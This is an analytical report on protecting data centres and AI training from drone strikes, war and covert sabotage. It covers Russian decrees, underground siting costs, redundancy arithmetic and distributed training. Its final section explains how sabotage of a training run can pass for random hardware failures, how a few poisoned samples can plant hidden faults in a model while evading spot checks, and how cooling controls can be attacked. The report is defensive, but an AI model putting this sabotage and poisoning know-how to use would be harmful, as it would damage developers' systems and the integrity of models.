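Russia has gone furthest in making owners responsible for protecting their sites. On 24 August 2026, President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which allows the state to take temporary control of poorly protected infrastructure. The decree followed months of Ukrainian strikes on oil refineries and, from July, on the warehouses of the online retailer Wildberries, according to The Insider's *Путин разрешил передавать государству активы компаний*. Ukraine first hit a Yandex site six weeks after the decree.

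*Critical Infrastructure Facilities Face the Risk of Temporary Administration* (2026), by the law firm Lidings, describes a decree that covers energy, industry, communications, transport, utilities and any other facility of particular importance to security, the economy or daily life. The decree does not name data centres, but operators assume it applies to them. The press office of RTK-TsOD, the data-centre arm of the state-controlled telecoms company Rostelecom, told Kommersant that data centres "definitely" fall under it.

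The government can act, on the president's instruction, if an owner:

- fails to take security measures, or takes them late;
- breaches security requirements;
- creates a threat to the facility's security or normal operation, which includes anti-drone measures that prove ineffective;
- fails to restore a damaged facility, or restores it late.

It can then place all or part of the company's property in Russia, along with its shares and property rights, under an administrator, normally the federal property agency. The administrator has all the powers of an owner except the power to sell, and its control has no time limit. The rules apply to both foreign and Russian owners.

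Lidings notes that the decree does not define when protection counts as ineffective and sets no deadline for repairs, which leaves officials wide discretion. A company could put up nets, suffer a strike and lose control of its site on the grounds that the nets had failed. First Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the government did not plan to use the power on a large scale. A source told Kommersant that the power was aimed at independent refineries and some private regional companies that had refused to pay for protection.

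The decree did not specify what counted as adequate protection. In late October, after the strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VK, the Digital Development Ministry gave some guidance in recommendations for all data centres in Russia, whether planned, under construction or in use, regardless of owner. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) and other accounts all rely on a copy of the recommendations that Kommersant obtained. The ministry sorts sites into three classes by how much harm their loss would cause.

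| Class | Sites | Outage that counts | Recommended building |
|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | Strategic sites that support key state functions | One hour or more | Underground, in rock or in a bunker |
| K2 | Sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry | Four hours or more | Solid above-ground building |
| K3 | Corporate sites whose loss mainly hurts the company | No threshold | Ordinary above-ground building |

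Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* gives the outage thresholds, and Klerk.ru's *Для российских ЦОДов определили правила защиты от беспилотников* gives the building types. Planners should also consider the distance to the border, airfields, energy sites and transport hubs, according to iXBT's *Стратегические российские дата-центры предложили прятать под землёй*.

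A Russian ministry wants strategic data centres that are still under construction to be built underground, according to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026). For existing sites, the ministry recommends camouflage and layers of defence, including reinforced structures, jamming and anti-drone systems. The structures should shield cooling and power as well as the server halls. The ministry also wants backup for critical services and a single centre through which operators can reach the military, the National Guard and the emergency services.

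These classes fit AI badly because they rank a site by how soon the state or the public would feel its loss, and a cluster that only trains models could stop for weeks before either noticed. On a literal reading, a supercomputer with a large share of the country's AI capacity could be classed as K3 and stay in an ordinary building.

The recommendations are not binding in themselves, but under the August decree an owner who ignores them would find it harder to argue that it had taken proper measures. Operators had already begun putting up nets, and industry sources expect the changes to raise prices by about 10% before inflation.

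### The cost and time of burial

An underground hall can protect servers from warheads that would go through any practical roof. But it needs rock supports, waterproofing, ventilated shafts, special fire and evacuation systems, and hoists to lower the equipment, as a Russian contractor explains in Digi24's *Măsuri disperate în Rusia*. Estimates of the extra cost vary with what they include.

An ordinary Russian data centre costs 1.2–1.3 billion roubles (about $15–16 million) per megawatt of computing load, and an underground one costs 30–40% more, according to UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*. Industry sources in Kommersant's *ЦОДы ищут бункер* put the premium at 40%, but said most of it was operating costs. If both are right, the total premium is higher than either figure.

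Larry Hall, whose company sells bunker space, estimates that an underground, nuclear-hardened data centre in the United States costs more than $2,000 a square foot, about twice as much as a new one above ground, according to Jones. This may be compatible with the Russian estimate, because Hall's price seems to cover mainly the concrete shelter, without power, cooling or servers. If the shelter made up a third of the construction cost, doubling its price would add about a third to the total. Reusing an old bunker can be much cheaper. Hall's firm priced an existing one of 54,000 square feet at $45 million, or about $830 a square foot.

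Estimates of construction time differ more. Hall expects an underground site to take more than three years, against one and a half to three for one above ground. The 2025 paper that introduced MAIM estimates three to five times as long as ordinary construction, or four and a half to fifteen years on Hall's above-ground figures. Hall's experience is mostly with sites smaller than a city block, and the MAIM paper is about very large ones, so both could be right. Even on Hall's estimate, a company that began digging today would open its site after its competitors had bought newer chips, and a rival state might strike before it was finished.

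In November Digital Development Minister Maksut Shadayev said he would rather see companies move data centres underground than abroad, according to Kommersant's *Минцифры предпочтет, чтобы дата-центры «уходили под землю», а не за границу*. The ministry plans to support regional data centres, possibly with cheap loans. Rostelecom is in talks with the mining company Nornickel about an underground site, perhaps in the Arctic. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has suggested using old open-cast mines, some 300 metres deep. The walls of such a pit would block a low-flying drone but not one diving from above.

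### Small bunkers and large clusters

The Russian estimates are for small sites. One expert forecasts that Russia will build five to ten underground data centres by 2031, each of 5–10 megawatts. Pionen, a Swedish site in a former nuclear shelter 30 metres down, has just over 1 megawatt of capacity. Project Rainier in Indiana had more than 1,000 megawatts of computing power in November, at least a hundred times as much as any of the forecast Russian sites.

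The costs cannot simply be multiplied, mainly because rock carries heat away slowly. Anton Averyanov, who heads the Russian IT group ST IT, told Kommersant that an underground site turns into something like a bathhouse. Removing 10 megawatts of heat with water that warms by 10°C takes a flow of about a quarter of a tonne a second. A gigawatt takes about 24 tonnes a second, with pipes and pumps to match, and the cooling towers or chillers must still be in the open air. The transformers would probably be outside as well. An attacker who could not reach the chips could stop them by hitting this equipment, which covers a large area at a gigawatt site.

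Underground sites are also vulnerable because power, cooling and data lines usually enter through a single shaft, so a well-placed hit or a flood can cut all of them. Nikita Tsaplin, who runs the Russian hosting company RUVDS, told Kommersant that this risk and the danger from sewage are among the reasons nobody currently certifies underground data centres. A large site could have several shafts, but this would cost more. Remote sites in the Arctic are also difficult to run because the region lacks main data cables and few specialists want to work there.

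A price per square foot is even less useful at this scale. At Hall's prices, putting Rainier's estimated five hectares of halls underground would add roughly $540 million, only 2% of the site's $24 billion cost. That figure leaves out the longer wait, the extra shafts and the cooling system, which probably cost far more than the concrete. Without these extra costs, companies would have little financial reason not to bury their largest sites.

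One Russian plan approaches the size of an AI cluster. MeGa Plast, a construction company in Omsk, has designed an underground site for 4,200 high-density AI racks, with 100 megawatts of recovered heat that would warm a 160-metre tower and its water park, according to CNews' *В России спроектирован первый подземный ЦОД*. The company puts the total investment at 15.58 billion roubles, or about 0.16 billion per megawatt. That is roughly an eighth of the average price of an ordinary Russian data centre, even though the plan includes the tower. The company is still looking for major investors, and its budget is not evidence that burial at this scale is affordable.

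Burying only the chips could still make sense for a country that cannot easily replace them. Replacing a supercomputer under sanctions could take up to two years, according to an estimate in Kommersant, compared with a few months for power and cooling equipment. With the chips underground, an attack on the surface equipment would disable the site for months instead of years.

### When hardening pays

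An owner can compare the price of hardening with the losses that it is likely to prevent. Let c be the cost of hardening as a share of the site's value, p the chance of an attack over the site's life, d the share of the value that an attack would destroy, and e the share of those losses that hardening would prevent. The expected saving is p × e × d, so hardening pays when

p × e × d > c, or p > c ÷ (e × d).

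Two of these numbers come from Roman Chustuzian, a senior investment director at the Russian firm Kama Flow. He said shelters, nets, sensors and duplicate connections might add 5–10% to the cost of a site, which he said did not compare with losing 87% of its value and months of work. His remarks appear in SIA.ru's *ЦОДы защитят от дронов*, and *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) uses the same figures. Nobody has published a good estimate of e. If e is one half, an owner should harden a site when the chance of attack is above about 11% (for c of 5%) to 23% (for c of 10%).

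The answer depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. It keeps d at 87% throughout.

| Case | c | e | Hardening pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chustuzian's figures | 5–10% | 0.5 | 11–23% |
| Same, but the protection works badly | 5–10% | 0.2 | 29–57% |
| Same, but counting servers worth as much as the building | 2.5–5% | 0.5 | 6–11% |
| Burial at the Russian premium | 30–40% | 0.9 | 38–51% |
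| Burial, counting servers worth as much as the building | 15–20% | 0.9 | 19–26% |

Chustuzian's construction prices exclude servers, which he told Kommersant cost more than the building and its engineering. If his 5–10% is also a share of the building alone, the true threshold is even lower than in the third row, especially at AI sites, because AI chips are expensive. But a loss of 87% is close to total, and many hits do less damage. Yandex, for example, lost only some sections at Kaluga. If a typical attack destroyed half the value, the threshold based on Chustuzian's costs would rise to 20–40%.

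The cost of downtime is a reason to spend more on protection. The trade publication ComNews estimated that a complete stoppage at Yandex would cost about 4 billion roubles a day, so three days would cost as much as a new 20-megawatt building without its servers. But Yandex never stopped completely, and a company with good backups would lose much less.

For Russian owners, a p of 11–23% is now plausible. Russia had 181 data centres in February, and Ukraine hit at least six in October, counting the Federal Tax Service's site. At that rate, about 3% a month, an average site's chance of being hit would pass through that range within four to eight months, and large and well-known sites would pass it sooner. The October rate may not last, but on these numbers an owner who expects the war to continue for another year has a good case for nets and screens. The case for burial is much weaker, except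 at sites with irreplaceable equipment.

Insurance prices give a rough idea of p in the Gulf. Standard property, cyber and business-interruption policies usually exclude war, so companies have to buy war cover separately. About a month into the war, this cover typically cost 6–8% of a property's value, against well under 1% in peacetime, according to Hindustan Times' *Insurance That Covered Terror, Not War, Leaves Companies Rushing for Cover*. If that is a yearly price and a hit destroys 87% of the value, it implies a chance of a hit of at most 7–9% a year, since the premium must also cover insurers' costs and profit. Over three years, the chance would be up to 19–25%, about the level at which Chustuzian's measures pay for themselves. The price was for real estate in general, and Iran had singled out American data centres, so the risk to them may have been higher.

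War cover on a gigawatt site worth $50 billion would have cost $3–4 billion at those rates. Világgazdaság's *Ripityára lőhetik a háborús övezetben rejtegetett amerikai adatközpontokat* (2026) reports a finding by the insurance broker Howden that data-centre capacity within 10–15 kilometres of active conflict zones in 2025 was equal to about 60% of the amount recorded over the previous five years. If builders keep choosing such places, more owners will face these prices. Insurance would pay for new equipment, but it cannot restore a customer's only copy of a database. Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, told Jones that the cheapest protection against that loss is a second copy in another region.

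## Spare capacity, dispersed sites and copies abroad

An owner who cannot keep every drone out can still limit the damage from losing a building. When a Russian strike destroyed MiroHost's data centre in Kyiv on 23 September, only about one in 20 customers was affected, because the company had already reserved computing capacity in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia. Olshansky, its president, told Stokel-Walker that two copies of something are always better than one, however well protected the one is. The preparation was expensive, since MiroHost had roughly doubled its capacity.

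### How a service moves to another site

A service survives the loss of its building if another site has a recent copy of its data and enough free machines to run it, and if users can reach that site.

Operators can keep the copy up to date synchronously, which means the system confirms a payment or a message only after both sites have stored it. Every confirmed record then survives if one site burns down, but each operation has to wait for a signal to reach the second site and return. The round trip takes about 1 millisecond over 100 kilometres of fibre and 50 milliseconds over 5,000, which badly slows a database that makes thousands of small changes in sequence. With asynchronous copying, the system confirms at once and sends the copy afterwards. Distance then hardly affects speed, but the last seconds or minutes of data are lost with the site. A nightly backup costs even less but can lose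 a whole day's data.

Users' devices find a service by looking up its name in the domain name system (DNS), and they store the answer for a period that the operator sets. After a failure the operator changes the DNS entry, but devices that stored the old answer keep trying the failed site until that answer expires. In a trade-press article reposted on longform.social, Brad Lassiter, head of the IT services company Last Tech, therefore advised Amazon's Gulf customers to shorten that period and check their routing rules.

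An operator without a second site has to restart the first, which can take much longer than repairing the building. On 19 August, a storm stopped an entire region of the AI cloud company Nebius. Engineers restored cooling and stabilised temperatures within about six hours. Restoring the platform took far longer because several steps needed manual work after the sudden loss of power, according to Nebius' *Incident post mortem analysis us central1 service disruption on august 19*. Customers' virtual machines and their disks came back last.

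### Why zones in one region fail together

Cloud companies offer nearby copies as a standard product. A region's availability zones have separate power and cooling but are close enough for synchronous copying to be fast. Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of one another.

Keeping copies in separate zones works well against ordinary faults. A substation that had run since 1960 failed for about three hours, cutting the main power supply to a Yandex data centre that housed one of the company's three cloud zones. Applications that customers had placed only in that zone went down, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Yandex data center experienced major outage caused by support substation*. Customers with a working copy in a second zone could switch to it.

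Availability zones are designed on the assumption that trouble will reach them one at a time, which does not hold in a war. A drone that can cross the Gulf can reach every building within a 100-kilometre circle. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian, 2026) attributes the March outages to strikes that damaged several sites at once, leaving the standard backups with nothing to fall back on.

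Zones can also share software. An opinion columnist for Interfax-Ukraine argues that a region's zones often depend on one management and security system, so a local failure can spread to all of them. Events at Yandex fit this argument. After the strike on Sasovo, customers had trouble creating new virtual machines on the platform, although two of its main data centres for cloud customers were still undamaged that day.

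### How much spare capacity is enough

Suppose a company has n sites of equal size and wants to keep serving everyone after losing any k of them. The remaining sites can carry the load only if average use beforehand was no higher than

(n − k) / n.

With six sites, a company that plans to lose one can run them at up to 83% of capacity. A company that plans to lose three must keep them half empty. If average use is u, and u is above the limit, the share of demand that goes unserved is

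1 − (n − k) / (n × u).

Six sites running at 70% of capacity handle as much work as 4.2 fully used sites. If three are lost, the other three can do only 3 sites' worth of that work, leaving about 29% of demand unserved. The table gives the results for six sites, and its last column shows how likely such losses are if each site independently has a 10% chance of failing over a given period.

| Sites lost | Highest use that still serves everyone | Unserved at 70% use | Unserved at 90% use | Chance of losing at least this many |
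|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 0% | 7% | 47% |
| 2 | 67% | 5% | 26% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 29% | 44% | 1.6% |
| 4 | 33% | 52% | 63% | 0.1% |

The last column shows why companies plan for the loss of one site, or perhaps two. Keeping sites half empty doubles the cost of the hardware, and a 1.6% chance of losing three sites seldom justifies that. But an attacker chooses its targets and keeps going until it runs out of drones or no longer has a reason to attack, so the losses are not independent. If there is also a 5% chance of a campaign that destroys three sites, the total chance of losing three rises from 1.6% to about 6.5%. Roughly three-quarters of that risk comes from the campaign, and better generators do not reduce that part.

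Yandex had prepared for the loss of one data centre by regularly holding drills in which it switched off one of its six sites and moved the load to the others, according to BBC News Russian, as cited in Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia's internet into crisis*. The cloud platform went into emergency mode after the third strike, and the analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean it had no spare capacity left. If he is right and the six sites were about equal, average use must have been above 50%, and nearer 67% or higher if Kaluga lost only a little capacity. That level of use is normal for a commercial company and would have been safe in peacetime.

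A company can also spread the same capacity over more sites. With twelve equal sites instead of six, losing three leaves 75% of capacity instead of 50%. *In wartime, megascale data centers may make way for distributed architectures* quotes Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, who expects some movement in this direction but warns that many small data centres are harder to build, cost more to maintain and work less efficiently, because operators must keep data current in all of them. Smaller sites are also cheaper to attack, so an enemy with enough drones may hit more of them.

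### What worked in 2026

Most of Amazon's customers in the Gulf recovered in other regions, which Amazon said they did "by restoring backups or copying data that remained accessible", according to Tom's Hardware. It helped a great deal that customers in Bahrain had at least a month between the first strike and the failure of the second zone in April. Most of them left in that time.

Yandex's customers had about three days between the first strike and the third. Moving a petabyte (a million gigabytes) over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes more than nine days even without interruption, so a large customer with no copy elsewhere on 8 October could not have finished making one by 11 October. Large customers therefore need a backup before the first strike. Warning time mostly helps smaller customers and those who only have to switch on backup systems they already have.

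Traffic between the Gulf and the rest of the world depends on a few fibre routes and landing points for undersea cables. Sean Gorman, head of Zephr.xyz and an Air Force contractor, says in DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* that damage to these could make it hard to shift work to other regions. An attacker who cut the cables before striking a data centre would prevent its operators from moving the data out.

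Yandex survived by moving its key systems to reserve sites owned by others, which the Digital Development Ministry helped it find at short notice, according to iXBT's *После ударов по трём дата-центрам «Яндексу» помогли экстренно перенести системы* (2026). The company would not say where the sites are. It also moved its three supercomputers and opened a new cloud zone, with a limited range of services, at an undisclosed location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy may protect such a zone for a while, especially if it occupies part of somebody else's building, but it would not protect a gigawatt site, which anyone can find in satellite images.

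Renting backup capacity from other providers works only while they have some to spare. Yandex advised its cloud customers to rent it from its competitors Selectel, K2Cloud and VK Cloud. A week later drones struck a VK site. VK reported no loss of service, but any customer who had moved there for safety was now relying on another provider that had been attacked.

Networks of automated accounts that spread Russian propaganda recovered fastest. Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation counted 2,231 posts from suspicious accounts on 9 October and 4,711 two days later, more than before the first strike. According to UA.News' *Russian botnets quickly resumed operations after attacks on Yandex data centers*, the networks aimed at foreign audiences were back in about 12 hours. The American internet company Cloudflare saw automated traffic disappear from Yandex's cloud and reappear from the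 same technical sources at other Russian hosts, including Selectel and Radist. The traffic it saw from Yandex's own search engine and cloud was 10–15% of the usual level, according to 24tv's *На людей плювати* (2026). Cloudflare sees only what crosses its own network, so the percentages are rough. The contrast makes technical sense, because a bot is a small program with almost no data, and its operator can restart it on any rented server.

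### What failed

The main loss was data stored in only one place. Bahrain's government had moved about 85% of its data to Amazon's Bahrain region since 2019, according to Amazon publications that DefenseScoop cites. By September, Amazon could not recover any data that customers had kept only in that region. It is unclear whether the government had copies elsewhere.

Yandex says that cloud customers who used its backup tools lost nothing. This account shifts some of the blame to customers who didn't use them, but it fits the pattern in the Gulf. Yandex has since switched backups on by default for all new virtual machines. A backup also has to be far enough from the original to survive the same disaster. In March 2021 a fire at one of Europe's largest data centres, in Strasbourg, took down 3.6 million websites, and many customers permanently lost their data because their backups were in the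 same building, according to DW.

Cloud companies already sell copies in distant regions, but many customers don't buy them. Doug Madory, who analyses internet traffic at the security company Infoblox, told Stokel-Walker that the reasons are cost and technical complexity. That decision may well be sensible for a small shop, but it is harder to defend for a bank or a ministry.

### Laws that keep data in the country

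Many governments require companies to keep some data, often personal or official records, on servers inside the country, so that their own courts and police have access and foreign governments do not. But these rules also put every copy within range of the same enemy. A provider may then have to choose between breaking the law by moving the data abroad and losing it. Kenny Huang, who chairs Taiwan's internet registry, describes this problem in CircleID's *The Kinetic Frontier* and proposes a "data emergency shelter protocol", under which companies could move encrypted data to agreed havens during a war without breaking localisation rules. No government appears to have adopted it yet.

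Russia had to improvise its arrangements for using data centres abroad. *Russia Has Backed Itself into a Corner* (Feoktistov, 2026) argues that the country's "sovereign internet" rules held companies back after the strikes. On 16 October the largest Russian internet companies asked for permission to store Russians' data abroad, according to SecurityLab's *Закон суров, но дата-центры горят* (2026). President Putin signed Decree No. 802 on 2 November, with immediate effect. It allows Russian services to use foreign computing capacity temporarily if a government commission approves each case and the Federal Security Service (FSB) agrees, according to iXBT's *Российские сайты и сервисы смогут «переезжать» в зарубежные дата-центры* (2026).

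The decree came 25 days after the first strike and ten days after Yandex had restored its key cloud services. A company that needs to move within hours cannot wait for a commission, so the decree will help mainly those that apply before they are hit.

The same decree gave owners of private data centres ten days to reserve 10% of their space and capacity, as Meduza's *Putin orders private data centers in Russia to reserve 10%* (2026) reports. Owners must hand over the reserve within 24 hours of the commission's request. Until then they may use it for ordinary business, so an owner whose site is full could have to evict paying customers within a day. The state pays for the capacity, up to a maximum price it sets, according to TechRadar's *Russian data centers ordered to save 10% of capacity for state use*. The decree mostly reallocates scarce capacity and adds little.

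That capacity is scarce because Russian data centres are about 90% full. On the figures in the table, six equal sites at that level could not absorb the loss of one. Alexey Borshchov of the software group Avandoc told Kommersant that interest in foreign capacity was growing before the strikes, and that inquiries at some data centres were about 50% higher from July to October than in the first half of the year (cited in CNews, *Своим доверия нет*, 2026). Most companies want a backup abroad and plan to keep their main systems in Russia.

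Kazakhstan is an obvious place for Russian companies to keep backups, and both Yandex and VK already have servers there. But its entire commercial data centre market is about the size of one large Russian facility. A cluster of almost 250 megawatts at Ekibastuz should open by 2028, but the developers are building it for American chips and an American tenant, and experts doubt that it will accept Russian customers. Russia's own internet shutdowns may also prevent companies from reaching backups abroad.

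### Data embassies

A government can avoid having to choose between obeying the law and keeping its data safe by agreeing terms with another state beforehand. Estonia keeps copies of important state databases, such as its population and land registers, in a data centre in Luxembourg, and it alone controls them. Under a 2017 agreement, Luxembourg's officials may not enter the premises without Estonia's permission, much as with an embassy, and the arrangement has become known as a data embassy.

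*Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence think-tank RUSI, cites Estonia's data embassy and Ukraine's wartime use of the cloud as evidence against hosting everything domestically. Ukraine kept expanding its online public services while Russia was bombing it. Ukrainian hosting companies have also kept backups on servers in the European Union, according to Mint.

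Russia's decree lets data leave the country but, unlike the Estonian model, gives the owner no protection where the data arrives, so a court or police force there could demand access to it. A treaty solves that problem but takes time to negotiate, and few countries have one. A data embassy holds one government's records, so it doesn't protect a bank's or an AI company's data unless the treaty covers private data too.

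RUSI adds that Iran named American technology companies as targets wherever they operated in the Gulf, so a government that moves its data to another cloud region run by the same American company may still be exposed to attack. Host countries may also hesitate to shelter another state's critical systems if doing so invites an attack.

### Using training capacity as a reserve

AI companies have spare capacity that banks lack, because they can stop training and use those chips to serve users. A developer with six full sites that spends nearly 70% of its chips on training, the share Clancy and Naugle cite, would need only about 1.8 sites' worth of chips for its users. It could in principle lose four sites and still answer every request by halting all training. In practice, some clusters would lack the right software or enough outside bandwidth to switch quickly, and the model weights would already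 have to be stored there. The spare capacity will also shrink as serving users takes up more of the chips.

Such a company would keep its customers but give up its next model, so an attack meant to slow that model down would have worked.

### Training across distant sites

A training run is harder to move than a service. Even with a checkpoint stored safely elsewhere, the developer needs another large cluster, and few exist. Mint points out that small sites near users cannot replace one, because a normal run needs very fast links between all its chips.

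Since 2023 researchers have been loosening that requirement with DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training). Several groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and train it separately on different data for many steps, then merge the results. A recent version from Google, described in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026), divides the weights into 24 fragments. After each step, every group sends one fragment to a central synchroniser, which runs on ordinary processors, so the whole model goes through it once every 24 steps. The synchroniser merges the fragments from whichever groups have sent them, giving more weight to groups that have processed more data, and returns the result. If a group breaks down, the others keep training and merging without it until it recovers.

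They tested the method on a model with 5 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) while simulating failures in a cluster of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average. Eight groups of chips did useful work 88% of the time, against 58% for a single cluster that could keep running without its failed chips. The resulting models performed about equally well, with average scores of 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 and 59.4 on image tests.

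Distance seems to slow training only slightly at this size. In another test, Douillard and colleagues ran half of a training job with four times the usual number of chips, with the extra ones spread over distant locations. The job took 62% of the normal time, almost exactly as expected if the extra chips had added no overhead. Conventional training took 80%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a run with 12 billion parameters across four American regions, over links of only 2–5 gigabits a second. It used 236 times less bandwidth than ordinary synchronised training and matched the quality of training in a single data centre.

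If the groups are in different places, losing a site slows the run without stopping it. A run spread over eight equal sites needs 14% longer for the remaining work if it loses one site, and twice as long if it loses four. A customer-facing service can't make up for lost sites by running longer, because it must turn people away as soon as demand exceeds capacity.

There are good reasons not to rely on this training method yet. Douillard and colleagues tested quality only on models of up to 9 billion parameters, while some openly published models have about a trillion. They simulated more than a million chips but used only thousands of real ones. *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?* (Acker, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier work had reached about 10 billion parameters and that researchers had hardly examined how well such models perform on practical tasks after further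 training. Douillard and colleagues report no harm to performance on such tasks, but again with small models.

Bandwidth is a manageable obstacle to training one model across several sites. A trillion parameters at two bytes each come to 2 terabytes, which takes almost an hour to send at 5 gigabits a second. If the sites exchange parameters every 24 training steps, and those steps take four minutes, each site would need about 67 gigabits a second in each direction. A large developer can lease that much fibre, although the cables then become another target.

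A more serious gap is that the simulations used random breakdowns, in which chips failed independently and each failed section came back after a delay. A bombed site may be out of service for a year, and an attacker might target the synchroniser first. The design assumes that the synchroniser keeps running on stable machines while the groups come and go. If it stopped, the groups could keep training for a while, but their copies of the model would drift apart. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) warns that missed synchronisations can make training unstable. It proposes a version that does not require exact merging across all groups. This version copes better with failed connections and keeps more chips busy, but it may make training less stable.

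Public evidence suggests that training small models across distant sites is a promising hedge against losing a site, but the method is unproven for the largest models. Google or others may have gone further without publishing their results. Even if the method works at full scale, a developer needs several large sites to use it.

Dispersal also makes a model easier to steal. In Google's design, every group holds a complete copy of the weights, so eight sites hold at least eight copies. A thief needs to reach only one of them, whereas an enemy would have to reach them all to destroy the model. If each site has a 1% chance of a successful theft in a year, and the thefts are independent, the chance that at least one theft succeeds across the eight sites is nearly 8%. The chance is higher if thieves look for the worst-guarded site.

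## Protection against covert sabotage by hackers, insiders and suppliers

An intruder who can copy a model's weights may also be able to alter them, or the code and data that produce them. Sabotage of a training run can be harder to notice than the bombing of a data centre, because the owner may see only a model that is slightly worse than expected.

### Why sabotage can pass for bad luck

At the rate Meta's engineers expect, a training cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 80 failures a day. If failures are random, the daily count often varies by nine either way, so a saboteur who caused five extra failures a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, the extra 150 failures would stand out, because the expected total is 2,400 and chance usually changes it by only about 49. But engineers can detect the excess only if they know the normal rate to within a few per cent, and on a new cluster they rarely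 do.

Sabotage that only lowers a model's quality is harder to detect than an outright failure, because a developer usually does a full-size training run once and has no undamaged version for comparison. Developers can use smaller runs to predict how good the model should be, but new designs also fall short of predictions without sabotage. Engineers may spend months looking for a mistake of their own, and a government that cannot show there was an attack has nobody to retaliate against.

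### RAND's five security levels

The usual standard for security at AI developers comes from RAND (2024), an American research institute. RAND listed 38 ways to steal model weights, from simple trickery to a military takeover, and sorted attackers into five groups by skill and money. Each security level is a set of measures designed to stop one of these groups. RAND estimated that an amateur might have less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting an existing weakness in the software that runs a model, while the most capable state would have more than an 80% chance.

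| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercrime groups and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The levels are about theft, so they are an imperfect guide to sabotage. A saboteur can ruin a training run by overheating the building, without accessing the weights. Many of the measures still help against both, because thieves and saboteurs often need the same access.

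RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) breaks level 3 down into 262 controls, adapted from a US government catalogue, against 31 of the more feasible attacks. The researchers expect a developer to need six to 12 months to put the controls in place. Another RAND report sets out five parallel levels for protecting algorithmic insights, the research ideas behind a model, and notes that many developers may already take the measures at the lower levels.

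Level 5 is much harder. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of its requirements and covers sabotage as well as theft. The assumed opponent has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft is meant to let developers reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so, so it concentrates on things that take years, such as buildings and chips. The contributors, who do not necessarily endorse the text, include OpenAI's security chief and Anthropic's deputy security chief.

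### Cooling and power controls

Computers control a data centre's chillers, pumps and power supply, and many of these computers accept connections from the companies that maintain the equipment. In October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperature until the shops had to throw away stock, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), a briefing from the American law firm WilmerHale. Tampering with the cooling in an AI data centre could force a shutdown or overheat the GPUs, according to an article on Mondaq.

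US agencies warn that state-sponsored hackers are already "pre-positioning" in American infrastructure networks, which means getting in now and keeping quiet access for use in a crisis. WilmerHale advises data-centre operators to search for such access using the steps that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, issued against Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US officials link to China. The search should concentrate on suppliers' connections, login credentials and any path from office computers to the plant. The firm also tells operators to:

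- keep power, cooling, security and tenants' systems on separate networks;
- switch off remote access by default, and log and time-limit any exceptions;
- find out which backup systems share a supplier, a substation or the same built-in software (firmware);
- test whether the site can run safely with no supplier support and no outside connection.

Separate networks work because an intruder who gets into the office e-mail has no route to the chillers. But they are inconvenient for technicians, who need to update the controllers, and every laptop or temporary link they bring in reopens a path. An intruder using a real technician's password is also hard to tell from the technician. A search that finds nothing is only modestly reassuring, because these hackers specialise in staying hidden. Temperature sensors and cut-outs on their own circuits are a sensible supplement, since they would still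 work if someone falsified the main readings.

General security standards may not be enough for AI data centers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) treats AI training sites as a separate class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value in one place and their likely attackers include states and sophisticated insiders. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (July 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, uses experience with supercomputers to look for security gaps.

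### Training data and code

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from sources they do not control. Help Net Security cites research showing that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a model stays nearly constant however large the collection is. This makes random checks almost useless. If an attacker planted 500 bad documents among a billion, a reviewer who read 10,000 chosen at random would have about a 0.5% chance of seeing even one. A rival that wants to slow a competitor down would gain more from making the whole model noticeably worse, but doing that with poisoned data is probably much harder than planting a specific hidden fault.

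Thiergart and colleagues propose holding all outside data in an isolated area until it passes automated screening and human review. They concede that even the best available detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers, and they call for research without promising that it will succeed.

Their rule for code is that nothing runs next to the most sensitive weights unless someone has tested, approved and cryptographically signed it. This stops an intruder from adding a program, but it won't catch a subtle flaw in a program that a reviewer has approved. Such flaws are likely to slip through because there is so much code. The think tank IFP says leading AI companies' codebases can reach billions of lines.

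Recovering a sabotaged training run depends on old checkpoints. If a developer discovers in week nine that someone tampered with the run in week three, it needs a checkpoint from before the tampering, and even with one it loses about six weeks of work. Storing every checkpoint is impractical. A nine-week run that saves one every ten minutes produces about 9,000, and for a model with a trillion parameters the weights alone would fill 18 petabytes. Keeping one a day would take about 126 terabytes, which is easily affordable.

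### What integrity checks can show

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes completely if anyone alters a single character. A developer that records a signed hash of every dataset, program and checkpoint can later check whether any of them has changed.

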